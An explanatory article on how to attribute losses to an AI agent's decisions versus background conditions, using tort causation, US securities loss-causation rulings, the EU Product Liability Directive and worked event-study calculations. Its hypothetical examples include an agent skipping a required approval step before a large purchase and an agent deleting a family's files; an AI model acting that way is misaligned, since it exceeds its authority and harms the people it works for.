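# Attributing Harm to an AI Agent's Decisions Rather Than to Background Conditions

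## What it means to separate a decision from its background

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, compile research and buy goods. When a loss follows an agent's action, the agent's choice is often only one of several things that went wrong. The market may also have fallen, the data may have been corrupt, or the backups may have been missing. Attributing the harm means working out how much of it the choice caused and how much would have happened anyway. Courts argued about this problem long before software existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

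In an invented example, a cable manufacturer lets an AI agent buy its copper. On Monday morning the warehouse holds 400 tonnes, and copper costs $10,000 a tonne. The agent orders another 600 tonnes at that price. Over the week, copper prices fall by 10% everywhere, for reasons unconnected with the firm, and by Friday the firm's 1,000 tonnes are worth $9 million instead of $10 million. How much of that $1 million loss should be attributed to the agent's decision?

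"Decision" here means only that the software selected one action when others were available. Definitions of "agent" vary more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, requires autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action on the outside world, and enough generality to take on new tasks. A program that only buys copper would not meet the last requirement. A wider definition that includes such programs is more useful for attributing harm, since a narrow system can lose as much money as a versatile one.

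An incident investigation examines what happened in a harmful event, why it happened, and what would have prevented it. The background conditions are everything that contributed to the outcome other than the decision under study. In the copper case, these include the price fall, the stock already in the warehouse and the lack of a cap on order size. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data or the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the incoming information) and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, but they arise from the other factors. A background condition can therefore contribute to the harm alongside a decision, as the price fall does, or by influencing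 the decision, as a corrupt stock count would if it led the agent to order too much.

### The but-for test and the speeding trolley

Courts usually begin with the but-for test. Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) sets out the test for a negligence case in four steps. The first two are to identify the injury and the conduct that the injured party complains of. The third is to imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, and with nothing else changed. The fourth is to ask whether the injury would, more likely than not, still have happened. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the speeding is not a but-for cause of the injury if a car at a safe speed could not have stopped in time either.

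Used alone, the test counts coincidences as causes. The standard illustration is *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a case from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. A motorman was driving his trolley car through the borough in a violent windstorm, well above the permitted eight miles an hour, when a chestnut tree blew down on the car and injured him. He sued the borough for leaving the tree standing. The borough answered that his speed had caused the accident, because a slower car would not have been under the tree when it fell. The judges found the argument ingenious but rejected it. They said it was "the merest chance" that his speed had brought him to the spot at that moment, since the same thing could have happened to a slow car and a fast one might have got clear.

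The judges of 1899 concluded that speed had not caused the accident at all. Judge Guido Calabresi drew a finer distinction in the Second Circuit's *Huey v. Anavex Life Sciences Corporation* (2026), a US federal appeals ruling on a shareholder's suit. Speeding was a but-for cause, since without it the trolley would have missed the tree. What was lacking was a causal link, the requirement that the conduct made this kind of harm more likely. Speeding put the trolley under the tree, but it does not make trees fall on trolleys. If vibration from fast cars had been loosening the roots, the link would have existed. (Calabresi's footnote gets the result wrong: it describes a plaintiff who failed for want of causation, whereas the speeding motorman was the plaintiff, and he won.)

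How the harm came about matters more than whether someone acted wrongly. The Pennsylvania judges remarked that if the tree had already been lying across the track, high speed might have made it impossible to stop, and the answer could have been different for the same car at the same speed.

A strong causal link can also fill a gap in the proof. If one person punches another and the nose breaks, a court infers that the punch broke it and leaves the attacker to show otherwise. The Second Circuit earlier reasoned the same way about a patient who fell ill after an excessive dose of a drug known to have that side effect. An investigator who finds a delete command in an agent's log, and sees that the files were gone a second later, is in much the same position as these courts.

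The law's third requirement, proximate cause, excuses a defendant whose conduct contributed to the harm when the connection is too remote or unforeseeable to justify liability. It is less clearly defined than the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the usual phrases (direct, foreseeable, not freakish, not coincidental) and adds that courts often treat them as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not. The Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, replaced the term with "scope of liability". The new name is a useful warning for an investigator, because much of what lawyers discuss under "proximate cause" is about where liability should stop.

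The but-for test can also miss causes. Robertson describes a 1928 Alabama case in which a company rented out a car with no brakes and the driver hit someone without ever touching the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would alone have prevented the accident, so neither fault was a but-for cause, and the company escaped liability. The same problem arises when an agent skips an approval step on a day when the approval software is broken and would have approved every order. Formal definitions of cause handle such cases in other ways, but the practical remedy is to test the two faults together as well as separately.

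### Three baselines for one loss

Any statement of how much harm a decision caused compares the decision with some alternative, called the baseline. The *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), written for American judges, defines economic damages as the position the injured party would have been in without the harmful act, minus the position it is actually in. The first position is hypothetical, and the two sides may make different assumptions about it. In one of the guide's examples, a copier company has used unlawful long-term contracts to keep customers from a rival. The rival calculates its loss as though there had been no contracts. The copier company assumes medium-term contracts, which it argues would have been lawful, and arrives at a much smaller sum.

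The copper purchase has at least three plausible baselines. In the first, there is no agent and nobody buys anything that week. In the second, a careful human sees that the factory needs 250 tonnes and orders that amount on Monday. In the third, the agent stops and asks a manager, who approves 250 tonnes on Wednesday, by which time copper costs $9,400.

| Baseline | Copper bought | Loss the firm would have had | Loss due to the decision |
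|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | None | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Careful human | 250 tonnes at $10,000 | $650,000 | $350,000 |
| Agent that stopped and asked | 250 tonnes at $9,400 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The no-agent baseline is the easiest to calculate and probably the least realistic, since a cable maker without a purchasing agent would have had someone else buying copper. It also leaves out a benefit of the purchase. Suppose that without new copper, a production line would have stood idle on Friday at a cost of $100,000. Allen and colleagues subtract any costs that the harmful act avoided, so the loss drops from $600,000 to $500,000.

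The careful-human baseline comes closest to Robertson's third step, which corrects the conduct and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose the agent ordered 600 tonnes because a faulty data feed showed an empty warehouse. The fault is a background condition, so it stays in the baseline. If a careful buyer would have checked the shelves in person, the decision still cost $350,000. If a careful buyer would have had no reason to doubt the feed and would also have ordered 600 tonnes, the decision cost nothing on this baseline, and investigators should turn to the feed.

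Asking first seems the natural baseline for an agent, because a developer or customer can make the agent pause for approval. But the resulting figure depends on a guess about what the manager would have said. If the manager had approved all 600 tonnes within minutes, the firm would still have lost $1.0 million, and the failure to ask would have made no difference. The best evidence is how that manager handled similar requests before.

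Part of the $500,000 loss is also a coincidence, like the falling tree. The 350 tonnes that the firm would never have bought account for $350,000. The other $150,000 is what the firm would have saved by buying the remaining 250 tonnes two days later, when copper happened to be $600 a tonne cheaper. The factory needed those tonnes anyway, and the price could just as easily have risen. The failure to ask is a but-for cause of the whole $500,000, but it has a causal link only to the loss on the surplus. Buying surplus copper makes a loss from falling prices more likely and larger, whereas ordering necessary copper on a Monday does not.

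An investigator can report all three figures, as long as the report states the baseline for each. A court awarding damages has to choose one. Allen and colleagues treat that choice as generally a legal question, on which opposing experts may be working from different instructions.

No baseline divides the loss into separate shares for the agent and the market. The firm would have lost nothing if prices had held steady, so the price fall is a but-for cause of the entire $1.0 million. Compared with what a careful human would have ordered, the agent's order is also a but-for cause of $350,000 of that loss. Adding the two figures gives $1.35 million because it counts the $350,000 twice: the firm lost that money on surplus copper, which required both the order and the price fall. "The whole market fell" is therefore a good answer for the $650,000 that a careful buyer would also have lost, but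 not for the other $350,000.

### Cause, amount and responsibility

Whether a decision caused a harm, how much of the harm it caused, and who should answer for it are separate questions that need different evidence. The first can have a clear answer even when the second has none. In *Berry*, the borough argued that even if speed had not caused the accident, it had made the injuries worse. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted that this might be so, but saw no basis on which a jury could separate the motorman's injuries from those he would have suffered at eight miles an hour.

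Responsibility requires more than causation. *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (Wright, 1987) divides it into three questions: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful aspect of the behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether some principle still excuses the defendant. Only the second is about causation. Wright discusses the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. An economist had called it absurd to say that the missing nail caused the fall. Wright replied that it was plainly one of the causes, but that holding it responsible would be absurd.

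The law sometimes imposes liability without one of the causal requirements. Shipowners must provide medical care for seamen who fall ill in service, whether or not the owner contributed to the illness. English courts, unlike American ones, can hold a fraudster liable for losses that followed the deceit by coincidence. An AI agent can also cause a loss without being liable for it. The agent's order may have caused $350,000 of the copper loss, but software cannot pay damages, and the people who should answer for the loss may be the managers who set no cap on orders or the vendor who sold the system without an approval step.

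People find these questions hard to keep apart. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave online participants short stories in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the AI as far more causal, at 80 on a 100-point scale against 42 for the user. When the user also ordered the hacking, the pattern reversed, with causal ratings of 62 for the AI and 82 for the user, and a larger gap in blame (47 for the AI and 87 for the user). Yet when the same participants were asked how likely the outcome would have been without each party, their answers did not differ reliably between the two. Their causal ratings evidently reflected something besides how much the outcome depended on each party, and Carro and Lagnado's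 explanation is that people saw the AI as lacking autonomy. In a further experiment with the roles reversed, participants judged the human more causal than the AI even for the same action.

These were fictional stories with the facts already settled, and the participants were not trained investigators. Still, a review panel that asks its members "what caused this?" may well collect opinions about control and fault. A safer question is whether the loss would have happened if the agent had ordered 250 tonnes.

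### One case and many cases

A claim about what purchasing agents do to firms in general differs from a claim about what one agent did to one firm. Wright calls the first kind a causal generalisation, such as "a blow to the nose often makes it bleed". It describes types of event, but only particular events cause injuries. To show that a particular blow caused a particular nosebleed, one has to show that both happened, that the other known conditions were present, and that no rival explanation fits the facts as well. On Wright's account, courts do not accept proof that something raised the chance of an injury as proof that it caused the injury. A causal link in the Second Circuit's sense is therefore normally needed in addition to but-for cause. It replaces separate proof of but-for cause only when the link is so strong that little else could explain the harm.

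Suppose that 100 cable makers use the purchasing agent and 100 similar firms do not, and that in the week of the price fall 30 of the users and 20 of the others are left with copper they cannot use. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the agent accounts for about ten extra cases among its users, but the comparison cannot show which ten. From the figures alone, there is about a one in three chance that the agent caused the surplus at a given firm among the 30. This estimate assumes that the agent never saves a firm from overbuying. If it prevents the mistake at some firms and causes it at others, it caused more than ten of the 30 cases.

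Conversely, an agent might reduce overbuying across the industry and still have caused it at one firm, where it misread kilograms as pounds. Average results would count in the vendor's favour but have almost no bearing on that firm's loss. An investigator could settle the cause of that loss with the order itself, the stock figures the agent received, and some way of finding out what it would have ordered if it had read the units correctly.

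## What courts require when the whole market fell

When investors sue a company in the United States over a false statement, usually after its share price has dropped, the company routinely replies that the whole market fell and the price would have dropped anyway. An investor who sues under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law against securities fraud, has to prove six things: the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, it did so knowingly or recklessly, the statement had to do with buying or selling shares, the investor relied on it, the investor lost money, and the misstatement, not other events, caused the loss. The sixth element is called loss causation.

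The Second Circuit explained in *Anavex* why investors must show loss causation as well as reliance, which is already a causal requirement. Reliance is essentially the but-for test, which asks whether the investor would have bought the shares without the lie. For widely traded shares this is easy to satisfy, because courts presume that an important lie distorts the market price and that anyone who pays that price relies on it. But reliance does not separate losses caused by the lie from other losses. An investor who had not bought the shares would have avoided every later fall in their price, whether the cause was the lie, a recession or a fire at the factory. Loss causation therefore requires a causal link between the lie and the loss, and proximate cause. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the investor to prove it.

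### Why an inflated price is not yet a loss

The leading case is *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2005. *The Loss Causation Requirement for Rule 10B-5 Causes of Action* (Ferrell and Saha, 2007) gives the dates. On April 15, 1997, Dura announced that it expected the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve its new asthma inhaler. On February 24, 1998, Dura cut its forecasts, citing slow sales of an antibiotic, and the shares lost about 47% the next day. The FDA's refusal to approve the inhaler became public only in November 1998. The shares dropped again but almost fully recovered within a week.

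The plaintiffs had bought shares between the first two dates. Their complaint about the inhaler alleged little more than that they had paid "artificially inflated prices" and suffered damage. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought this was enough because it believed the injury happened at purchase.

The Supreme Court disagreed, for three reasons that Wiley Rein's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Price Inflation Approach* (2005) summarises. One was logical. Suppose a share would sell for $40 if investors knew the truth, and a lie lifts the price to $50. A buyer who pays $50 can resell the share for $50 the next morning, and the lie has then cost her nothing. It costs her $10 only if the truth comes out while she still holds the share. If she sells at a lower price before then, the fall may reflect a weaker economy, changed investor expectations, or news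 about the industry or the firm. Given this "tangle of factors affecting price", the justices reasoned, logic shows only that an inflated purchase price will sometimes contribute to a later loss.

The Court's second reason was precedent, since the old common-law action for deceit had always required an actual loss. The third was the purpose of the statute, which is to protect investors against losses caused by lies, not to insure them against falling markets. The Court required a complaint to give only "some indication of the loss and the causal connection" that the investor had in mind, but the Dura investors had not done so.

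The February fall was much larger than the other, so its cause mattered. Accounts of the February announcement differ slightly. Wiley Rein reports that it did not mention the inhaler, while *Securities Fraud* (Seitzinger, 2005), a briefing for Congress, lists cost overruns on the inhaler among the company's reasons. Either way, the trial judge found nothing in the complaint to connect the February fall with the FDA's refusal, which was still months away.

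An agent's purchase has the same two stages. On Monday the copper agent exchanged $6 million for copper worth $6 million, so the firm was no poorer. The order exposed the firm to a fall in the copper price, and the firm lost money when the price later fell. An investigator therefore has to explain both how the exposure arose and how it turned into a loss.

*Dura* left a harder problem, which Ferrell and Saha illustrate with a maker of widgets. The company falsely states that it has spare capacity, and its shares rise from $80 to $100. An investor buys at $100. The European Union then puts a tariff on widgets, demand drops, spare capacity is worth half as much, and the shares fall to $90. The investor sells while the lie is still undiscovered. Some commentators and courts would let this investor recover. The but-for comparison supports recovery, because without the lie the investor would have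 paid $80 for a company with no spare capacity to lose value, so the lie and the tariff together cost $10. Ferrell and Saha read *Dura* as requiring a corrective disclosure, meaning news that reveals the truth a misstatement had hidden, so on their reading this investor recovers nothing.

That requirement suits shares better than it suits other assets. A lie about a share harms investors mainly through what the market believes, so it makes sense to look for the damage when the lie is discovered. Surplus copper, by contrast, loses value whether or not anyone has noticed the agent's mistake.

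### When everyone else lost money too

A few months before *Dura*, the Second Circuit decided *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch*, which Restey and Ganesh describe in *Second Circuit Expands Loss Causation Pleading Requirements*. Merrill Lynch's analysts had recommended shares in internet companies, allegedly without believing their own recommendations, to win investment banking business from those companies. The shares collapsed, along with nearly every other internet share, and investors sued.

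The investors lost the case. The judges required a direct relationship between the hidden information and the loss. An investor could show this by pointing to a bad market reaction when the truth came out, or by showing that the risk the lie had concealed later caused the loss. The investors had done neither, and the research reports included warnings that the companies were volatile. The judges added, in a principle later courts have often quoted, that fraud is less likely to have caused a loss when the loss coincides with a marketwide fall that causes comparable losses to other investors.

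The principle depends on the losses being "comparable." If internet shares in general fell by 60% and the recommended ones also fell by 60%, the general collapse accounts for the whole loss. If the recommended shares fell by 85%, the collapse accounts for most of the loss but is no evidence about what caused the rest. Under the principle, a falling market makes the fraud a less probable cause without ruling it out, but *Lentell* gave no method for calculating how much less probable.

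### *Anavex* step by step

The Second Circuit returned to the problem on June 26, 2026, in *Anavex*. Anavex was testing a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disease of the nervous system. Its preferred measure of success included scores taken during treatment, so a trial could look positive even if the patients were no better at the end than at the start. On February 2, 2023, the company announced that it had received the FDA's "input" on its measures. Quintessa Huey, a shareholder, alleged that this falsely implied approval. On February 7, the chief executive told analysts that the main trial would not use the measure after all.

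Huey treated that call as the corrective disclosure. But the shares rose 5.8% that day, then fell 7.0% the next day and 4.8% the day after. On all three days, the leading market indices moved in the same direction as Anavex. The trial judge dismissed the suit, mainly because the price had gone up when the truth came out.

The appeals judges upheld the dismissal but did not accept that reasoning. They started with the usual standard for a complaint, which requires a causal explanation to be plausible, not merely possible. How much the investor must explain depends on how plausible the causal link looks at first. If a seller lies about a house and a storm then destroys it, the loss looks like a coincidence, and the buyer has to explain why it was not. If the seller falsely called the house hurricane-proof and a hurricane destroys it, the link is plausible from the start. The seller then has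 to show, for example, that the hurricane was strong enough to destroy even a hurricane-proof house.

In this example, the seller's defence compares the loss with a good baseline, which is what the same storm would have done to a house that matched the description. Evidence that the storm was severe, or that many ordinary houses also fell down, does not defeat the claim.

The judges then rejected any rule that the price must fall on the day of the disclosure. If a company corrects a lie on a day when the market rises sharply and its own shares barely rise, its investors still have less money than they would otherwise have had. News can also arrive at 3:59 on a Friday afternoon, a minute before the New York Stock Exchange closes, which is too late to expect a reaction before Monday. The First, Fifth and Ninth Circuits had already rejected such a rule.

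A delay between the correction and the loss raises the investor's burden. If the company corrects the lie on a Tuesday morning, in a widely followed call, and the loss comes a week later, the investor must explain why the market took so long. That is difficult, and also awkward, because courts grant investors in such suits the presumption of reliance on the assumption that prices absorb news quickly. An investor who argues that the market was slow to understand the news weakens that assumption and may lose the presumption.

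Following *Lentell*, the judges held that an investor whose losses coincide with a general market decline must plead more to connect those losses with the misstatement. They also held that, when deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a trial judge may look up well-known price indices, as they themselves did with the Nasdaq Composite, but should not carry out an event study (a statistical test of whether a price moved more around an event than its normal behaviour predicts) or a complex division of the loss. The party asserting the causal connection must do that analysis.

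Huey had pleaded little beyond the fall itself. On appeal she argued that the disclosure was technical and that investors needed time to understand it, but the judges found this argument weak and absent from her complaint. They also refused to count a much larger fall in January 2024, when the drug's trial failed and the shares dropped from $9.31 to $6.05. The company had corrected the one statement still at issue long before then. The trial result was news about the drug, and Huey's broader claim that the company had hidden the drug's weakness had already failed on other grounds.

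The ruling is least satisfying on the third day. The judges observed that Anavex lost only 1.6% from February 6 to February 8, while the Nasdaq was roughly flat, and that on February 9 Anavex fell 4.8% and the Nasdaq fell 1.0%. They acknowledged that Anavex fell notably more than the market that day, but counted the day against Huey because the market had also fallen. A 1.0% decline in the market does not obviously explain a 4.8% decline in one stock. Small drug stocks move a good deal for no visible reason, so the gap may well have been noise, but finding out requires the kind of calculation that the judges had left to the parties.

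Restey and Ganesh think the decision significantly expands what investors must plead. They say it leaves open whether a delayed fall is enough if it clearly departs from the market, whether an immediate fall is enough if it matches the market, and what the required "more" consists of. Trial judges will have to decide these questions case by case.

### Rulings that pull in other directions

Other federal appeals courts have been deciding similar cases, and an investor's chances depend partly on where the suit is filed. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit revived a suit against NextEra, the parent of Florida's largest electric utility. Judge Tjoflat (2025), in *City of Hollywood Police Officers Retirement System v. NextEra Energy, Inc.*, recounts the allegations, which no court has yet tested. The investors allege that the utility secretly financed "ghost" candidates to split the vote against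 politicians it disliked, and that executives denied this to the press and investors. Then, on January 25, 2023, the company announced the sudden departure of the utility's chief executive, published a longer warning about legal risks, and filed a severance agreement that let it reclaim his pay if he was convicted of certain crimes. The shares fell 8.7% that day, erasing more than $14 billion of market value.

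The trial judge had dismissed the case because no single announcement revealed that the earlier denials were false. Tjoflat replied that companies seldom announce their own fraud and that investors can put several hints together. A disclosure need only reveal enough of the truth to make investors doubt the earlier statement. The misstatement need not be the only cause of the fall, since share prices move for many reasons, but it must be a "significant contributing cause". The complaint must rule out other explanations well enough to make that a reasonable inference.

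The pension funds suing NextEra could do this. The Dow Jones index rose by 0.02% that day, the company's financial results were good, and the fall in its share price was among its five worst in 25 years. Within days, several analysts also blamed the fall on the political scandal. Their reports show what informed people thought before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to favor one explanation, although analysts explaining a price fall are often guessing too.

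The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in February 2026, in a suit against the bank Comerica that the law firm Paul Weiss describes. The decision is unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent. After an article in May 2023 reported regulatory compliance failures at the bank, its shares lost 7.4% over two days. The judges upheld the dismissal because the fall was "modest, typical, and quickly reversed". The fall was smaller than a 10% drop that the same court had called modest in an earlier case, and Comerica's shares moved by more than 7.4% on 12 of the 43 trading days around the article. The price recovered over the next two days, then stayed above its old level for about four months.

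These three considerations are not equally useful. Size alone is a poor guide, because NextEra's 8.7% fall would also count as modest beside a 10% threshold, though it was extraordinary for a large utility on a quiet day. Comparing the fall with the share's usual movements is much better, because it shows how often the share falls that far without a scandal. But a fall of typical size can still include real harm. Investors were nervous about regional banks in the spring of 2023, after several had failed, so a real loss of a few per cent would have been hard to see.

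Part of the disagreement comes from different rules about what a complaint must contain. The Ninth Circuit requires investors to plead loss causation "with particularity", the stricter standard that applies to the fraud itself. The Second and Eleventh Circuits require only the ordinary short and plain statement. The same complaint might therefore survive in the Eleventh Circuit and fail in the Ninth, even if the judges agree on what caused the loss.

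The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, also considered a case in which the share price recovered quickly. Ocugen, a small drug company, announced in April 2024 that it would restate 15 quarters of accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Third Circuit scraps 30-year stock-price test in securities fraud case* (2026), its shares fell from $1.54 to $1.38 and regained the loss within two trading days. The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit under an old Third Circuit rule that a misstatement cannot have been important if the price hardly moves after the truth comes out. On September 30, 2026, the appeals judges abandoned the rule, set aside most of the dismissal and sent the case back.

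This ruling can be reconciled with *Comerica* because the two concern different elements. As Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) explains, the Ocugen judges were deciding materiality, which is whether the hidden facts would have mattered to a reasonable investor at the time of the investment. A lie can be material without causing investors a loss, so Ocugen could still win on loss causation by pointing to the same two-day recovery. Its investors could argue that unrelated good news lifted the price. If so, the recovery, like a market crash, would not settle whether the lie caused harm.

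The longest-running of these disputes is a pension fund's suit against Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage company, arising from the 2008 crash. The Sixth Circuit let the case past the pleading stage in 2016, on the theory that a risk the company had concealed later came true. The court revived the suit in August 2026, and Martinez (2026), in *Judge slams delays in revived 2008 Freddie Mac fraud lawsuit*, reports that the fund may relitigate its claim that the company misled investors about its exposure to subprime loans. The revival does not establish what caused the loss. The Second Circuit, in New York, rejected another pension fund's suit against Freddie Mac in 2013 because the fund had not adequately pleaded loss causation.

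Suits like these are harder than *Lentell* because the market crash and the alleged lie involve the same assets. If a company hides how many risky mortgages it holds, a collapse in risky mortgages is the danger it hid, so the collapse is not a wholly separate explanation for the loss. But the lie does not explain the whole loss either, because a company that had been honest about the same mortgages would also have lost value in 2008, from a lower starting price. The useful comparison is with companies that held similar loans and disclosed them.

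### Who pays when nobody can tell

The burden of proof determines who bears a loss when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence in 100 suits cannot show whether a company's lie or the market's fall caused the investor's loss, and that the lie was in fact the cause in 40 of them. If investors carry the burden, all 100 lose, including the 40 who should have won. If companies carry it, all 100 investors win, and 60 companies pay for losses they did not cause.

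American securities law makes investors bear losses that they cannot show were caused by fraud rather than by a falling market. *Dura* argues that a suit for fraud would otherwise become "a partial downside insurance policy", and anyone who had bought shares in a dishonest company could recover recession losses from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can still sue such a company without proving that anyone lost money. The argument against the rule is that companies risk the least in damages for fraud during a crisis, when they can blame investors' losses on the falling market.

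Investors also face this burden early. Under the 1995 Act, they generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. This restriction is tolerable in cases about share prices, because the prices, indices and analysts' reports are all public. A customer suing an AI agent's vendor could be much worse off, because the vendor may hold the only full record of what the agent received and did.

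### Presumptions in the European Union

The European Union divides the burden of proof differently for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier.

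If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer then has to disprove the link, as with the hurricane-proof house. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it does not. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

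Huey lost because she had not dealt with the falling market as a rival explanation. Under the directive, by contrast, a claimant who benefits from a presumption can leave the rival explanation to the manufacturer, who has to prove it. The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm, although the injured person's own fault can reduce it. The product must still be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and one bad decision does not necessarily make an agent defective.

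Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for a few kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, and damage to property other than the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes. Claimants can recover financial losses that result from this damage, such as wages lost through an injury, but not pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data.

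A family whose AI agent deletes its photographs could therefore use the presumptions if the photographs were lost. If the family can restore them from a backup at no cost, there may be nothing to compensate. The cable manufacturer with its surplus copper could not use the presumptions, because it is a company and has lost only money. Its claim would depend on its contract with the vendor and on national law, under which the claimant normally has to prove causation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with a presumption of causation for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

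## Event studies of a single company's share price

The *Anavex* judges did not calculate whether a 4.8% fall in a small drug company's shares was unusual on a day when the market fell 1.0%. Economists answer such questions with an event study. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, traces the method back to 1933. Academics mostly use it to average the effect of one type of event, such as a merger, over many companies. Applying it to one company, often on one day, as lawyers do, is much harder. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, 2018) reports that many American courts now prefer or even require an event study in a securities fraud suit.

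### From a price change to dollars per share

The expert first chooses the event and the window, the period over which to measure the price. In a fraud suit the event is usually the day the company told the lie or corrected it, and the window is usually that single day. A longer window captures slow reactions but also more unrelated price movement. In 2016 a federal judge in California rejected a two-day window for this purpose.

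The next step is to estimate how the share normally behaves, using several hundred days that have nothing to do with the alleged fraud. The usual tool is the market model:

R = a + b·Rm + e

Here R is the share's return (its percentage change in price over a day), and Rm is the return on a market index. The number b is the share's sensitivity to the market. If b is 1.5, the share tends to move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. The number a is the share's average return when the market is flat, and is normally close to zero. The last term, e, is the part of the day's movement that the market does not explain. A regression finds the values of a and b that fit the data best, and the standard deviation of e measures the share's daily noise. Many experts add a second index of companies in the same industry.

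The expert then puts the market's return on the event day into the equation to get the share's expected return. Subtracting this from the share's actual return gives the abnormal return, the part of the price change that market and industry movements do not predict.

To judge whether the abnormal return is unusual, the expert divides it by its standard error, which for a single day is roughly the daily noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the result will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 on only 5% of ordinary days, and experts conventionally call such a result statistically significant. Multiplying the abnormal return by the price before the event converts it to dollars per share, which a court can use to calculate damages.

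### The Anavex prices

The Second Circuit's opinion gives four closing prices for Anavex in February 2023: $11.11 on February 6, $11.75 on February 7 (the day the chief executive corrected the company's statement), $10.93 on February 8 and $10.41 on February 9. A real study would estimate a, b and the noise from a year or more of earlier prices. The calculation below assumes instead that a is 0, b is 1, the noise is 5% a day, and one day's noise is unrelated to the next day's.

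| Window | Anavex | Nasdaq | Abnormal return | Standard error | Ratio | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 close to February 8 close | -1.6% | +0.2% | -1.8% | 7.1% | -0.3 | -$0.20 |
| February 9 | -4.8% | -1.0% | -3.8% | 5.0% | -0.8 | -$0.41 |
| All three days | -6.3% | -0.8% | -5.5% | 8.7% | -0.6 | -$0.61 |

On February 9, for example, the share price fell 52 cents. The market's 1.0% fall accounts for 11 cents, leaving 41 cents. The standard error grows with the square root of the number of days, so it is 5% for one day and 7.1% for two.

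None of the ratios is close to 1.96. On these assumptions, the February 9 price is compatible with anything from a loss of $1.48 a share to a gain of $0.66. The judges were therefore probably right that the fall proved little.

The result depends much more on the noise than on b. Raising b to 2 would only shrink the February 9 abnormal return from -3.8% to -2.8%. But if the noise were 1.7% a day, a return of -3.8% would be 2.2 standard errors from zero and would count as significant. Noise of 5% is plausible for a small drug company whose shares had just risen 5.8% and fallen 7.0% on consecutive days, but an expert witness would have to measure it.

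The choice of window matters too. The correction came on the morning of February 7, so the standard window is February 7 alone, when the price went up. February 9 stands out only because the share did badly that day. An expert who tests the worst of several days will find "unusual" falls far more often than 5% of the time.

### Halliburton and the right test for one day

Fisch and colleagues did a full event study of Halliburton, an oil-services company whose investors accused it of making misstatements between 1999 and 2001, many about its asbestos liability. Using 593 ordinary trading days, they found that Halliburton's shares moved about 0.9% for every 1% move in an index of its closest peers, and a further 0.2% for every 1% move in an energy index. The daily noise, meaning movement the indexes didn't explain, was 1.745%. They calculated abnormal returns for the six days on which the truth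 had allegedly come out.

| Date | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2001 | Asbestos verdict in Maryland | -42.4% | 0.3% | -42.7% |
| August 9, 2001 | More detail on asbestos claims | -4.5% | 0.6% | -5.1% |
| December 4, 2001 | Judgments in Texas and elsewhere | -0.7% | 2.9% | -3.6% |
| December 21, 2000 | $120 million charge | -2.0% | -0.8% | -1.2% |
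| October 30, 2001 | Verdict in Mississippi | -5.2% | -4.3% | -0.9% |
| June 28, 2001 | Another firm asks for help with asbestos claims | -3.8% | -3.1% | -0.8% |

Halliburton's shares fell by 5.2% on October 30, but the model predicted a fall of 4.3%. On December 4 they hardly moved, although they should have risen by almost 3% because similar companies did well that day. December 4 was therefore the worse day relative to what was expected, but someone looking only at Halliburton's own price would have picked October 30.

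The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors would require an abnormal fall of 3.42% at Halliburton. Fisch and colleagues think this cut-off is wrong for a fraud suit because it allows for unusual movements in both directions, and an investor who says that a correction lowered the price cannot win by showing an unusual rise. Only 2.5% of ordinary days fall below the lower cut-off, so courts that mean to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm accept only half that risk and miss more real effects. The proper one-sided cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, or a fall of 2.87%. The difference between the two cut-offs came to nearly $100 million of Halliburton's market value.

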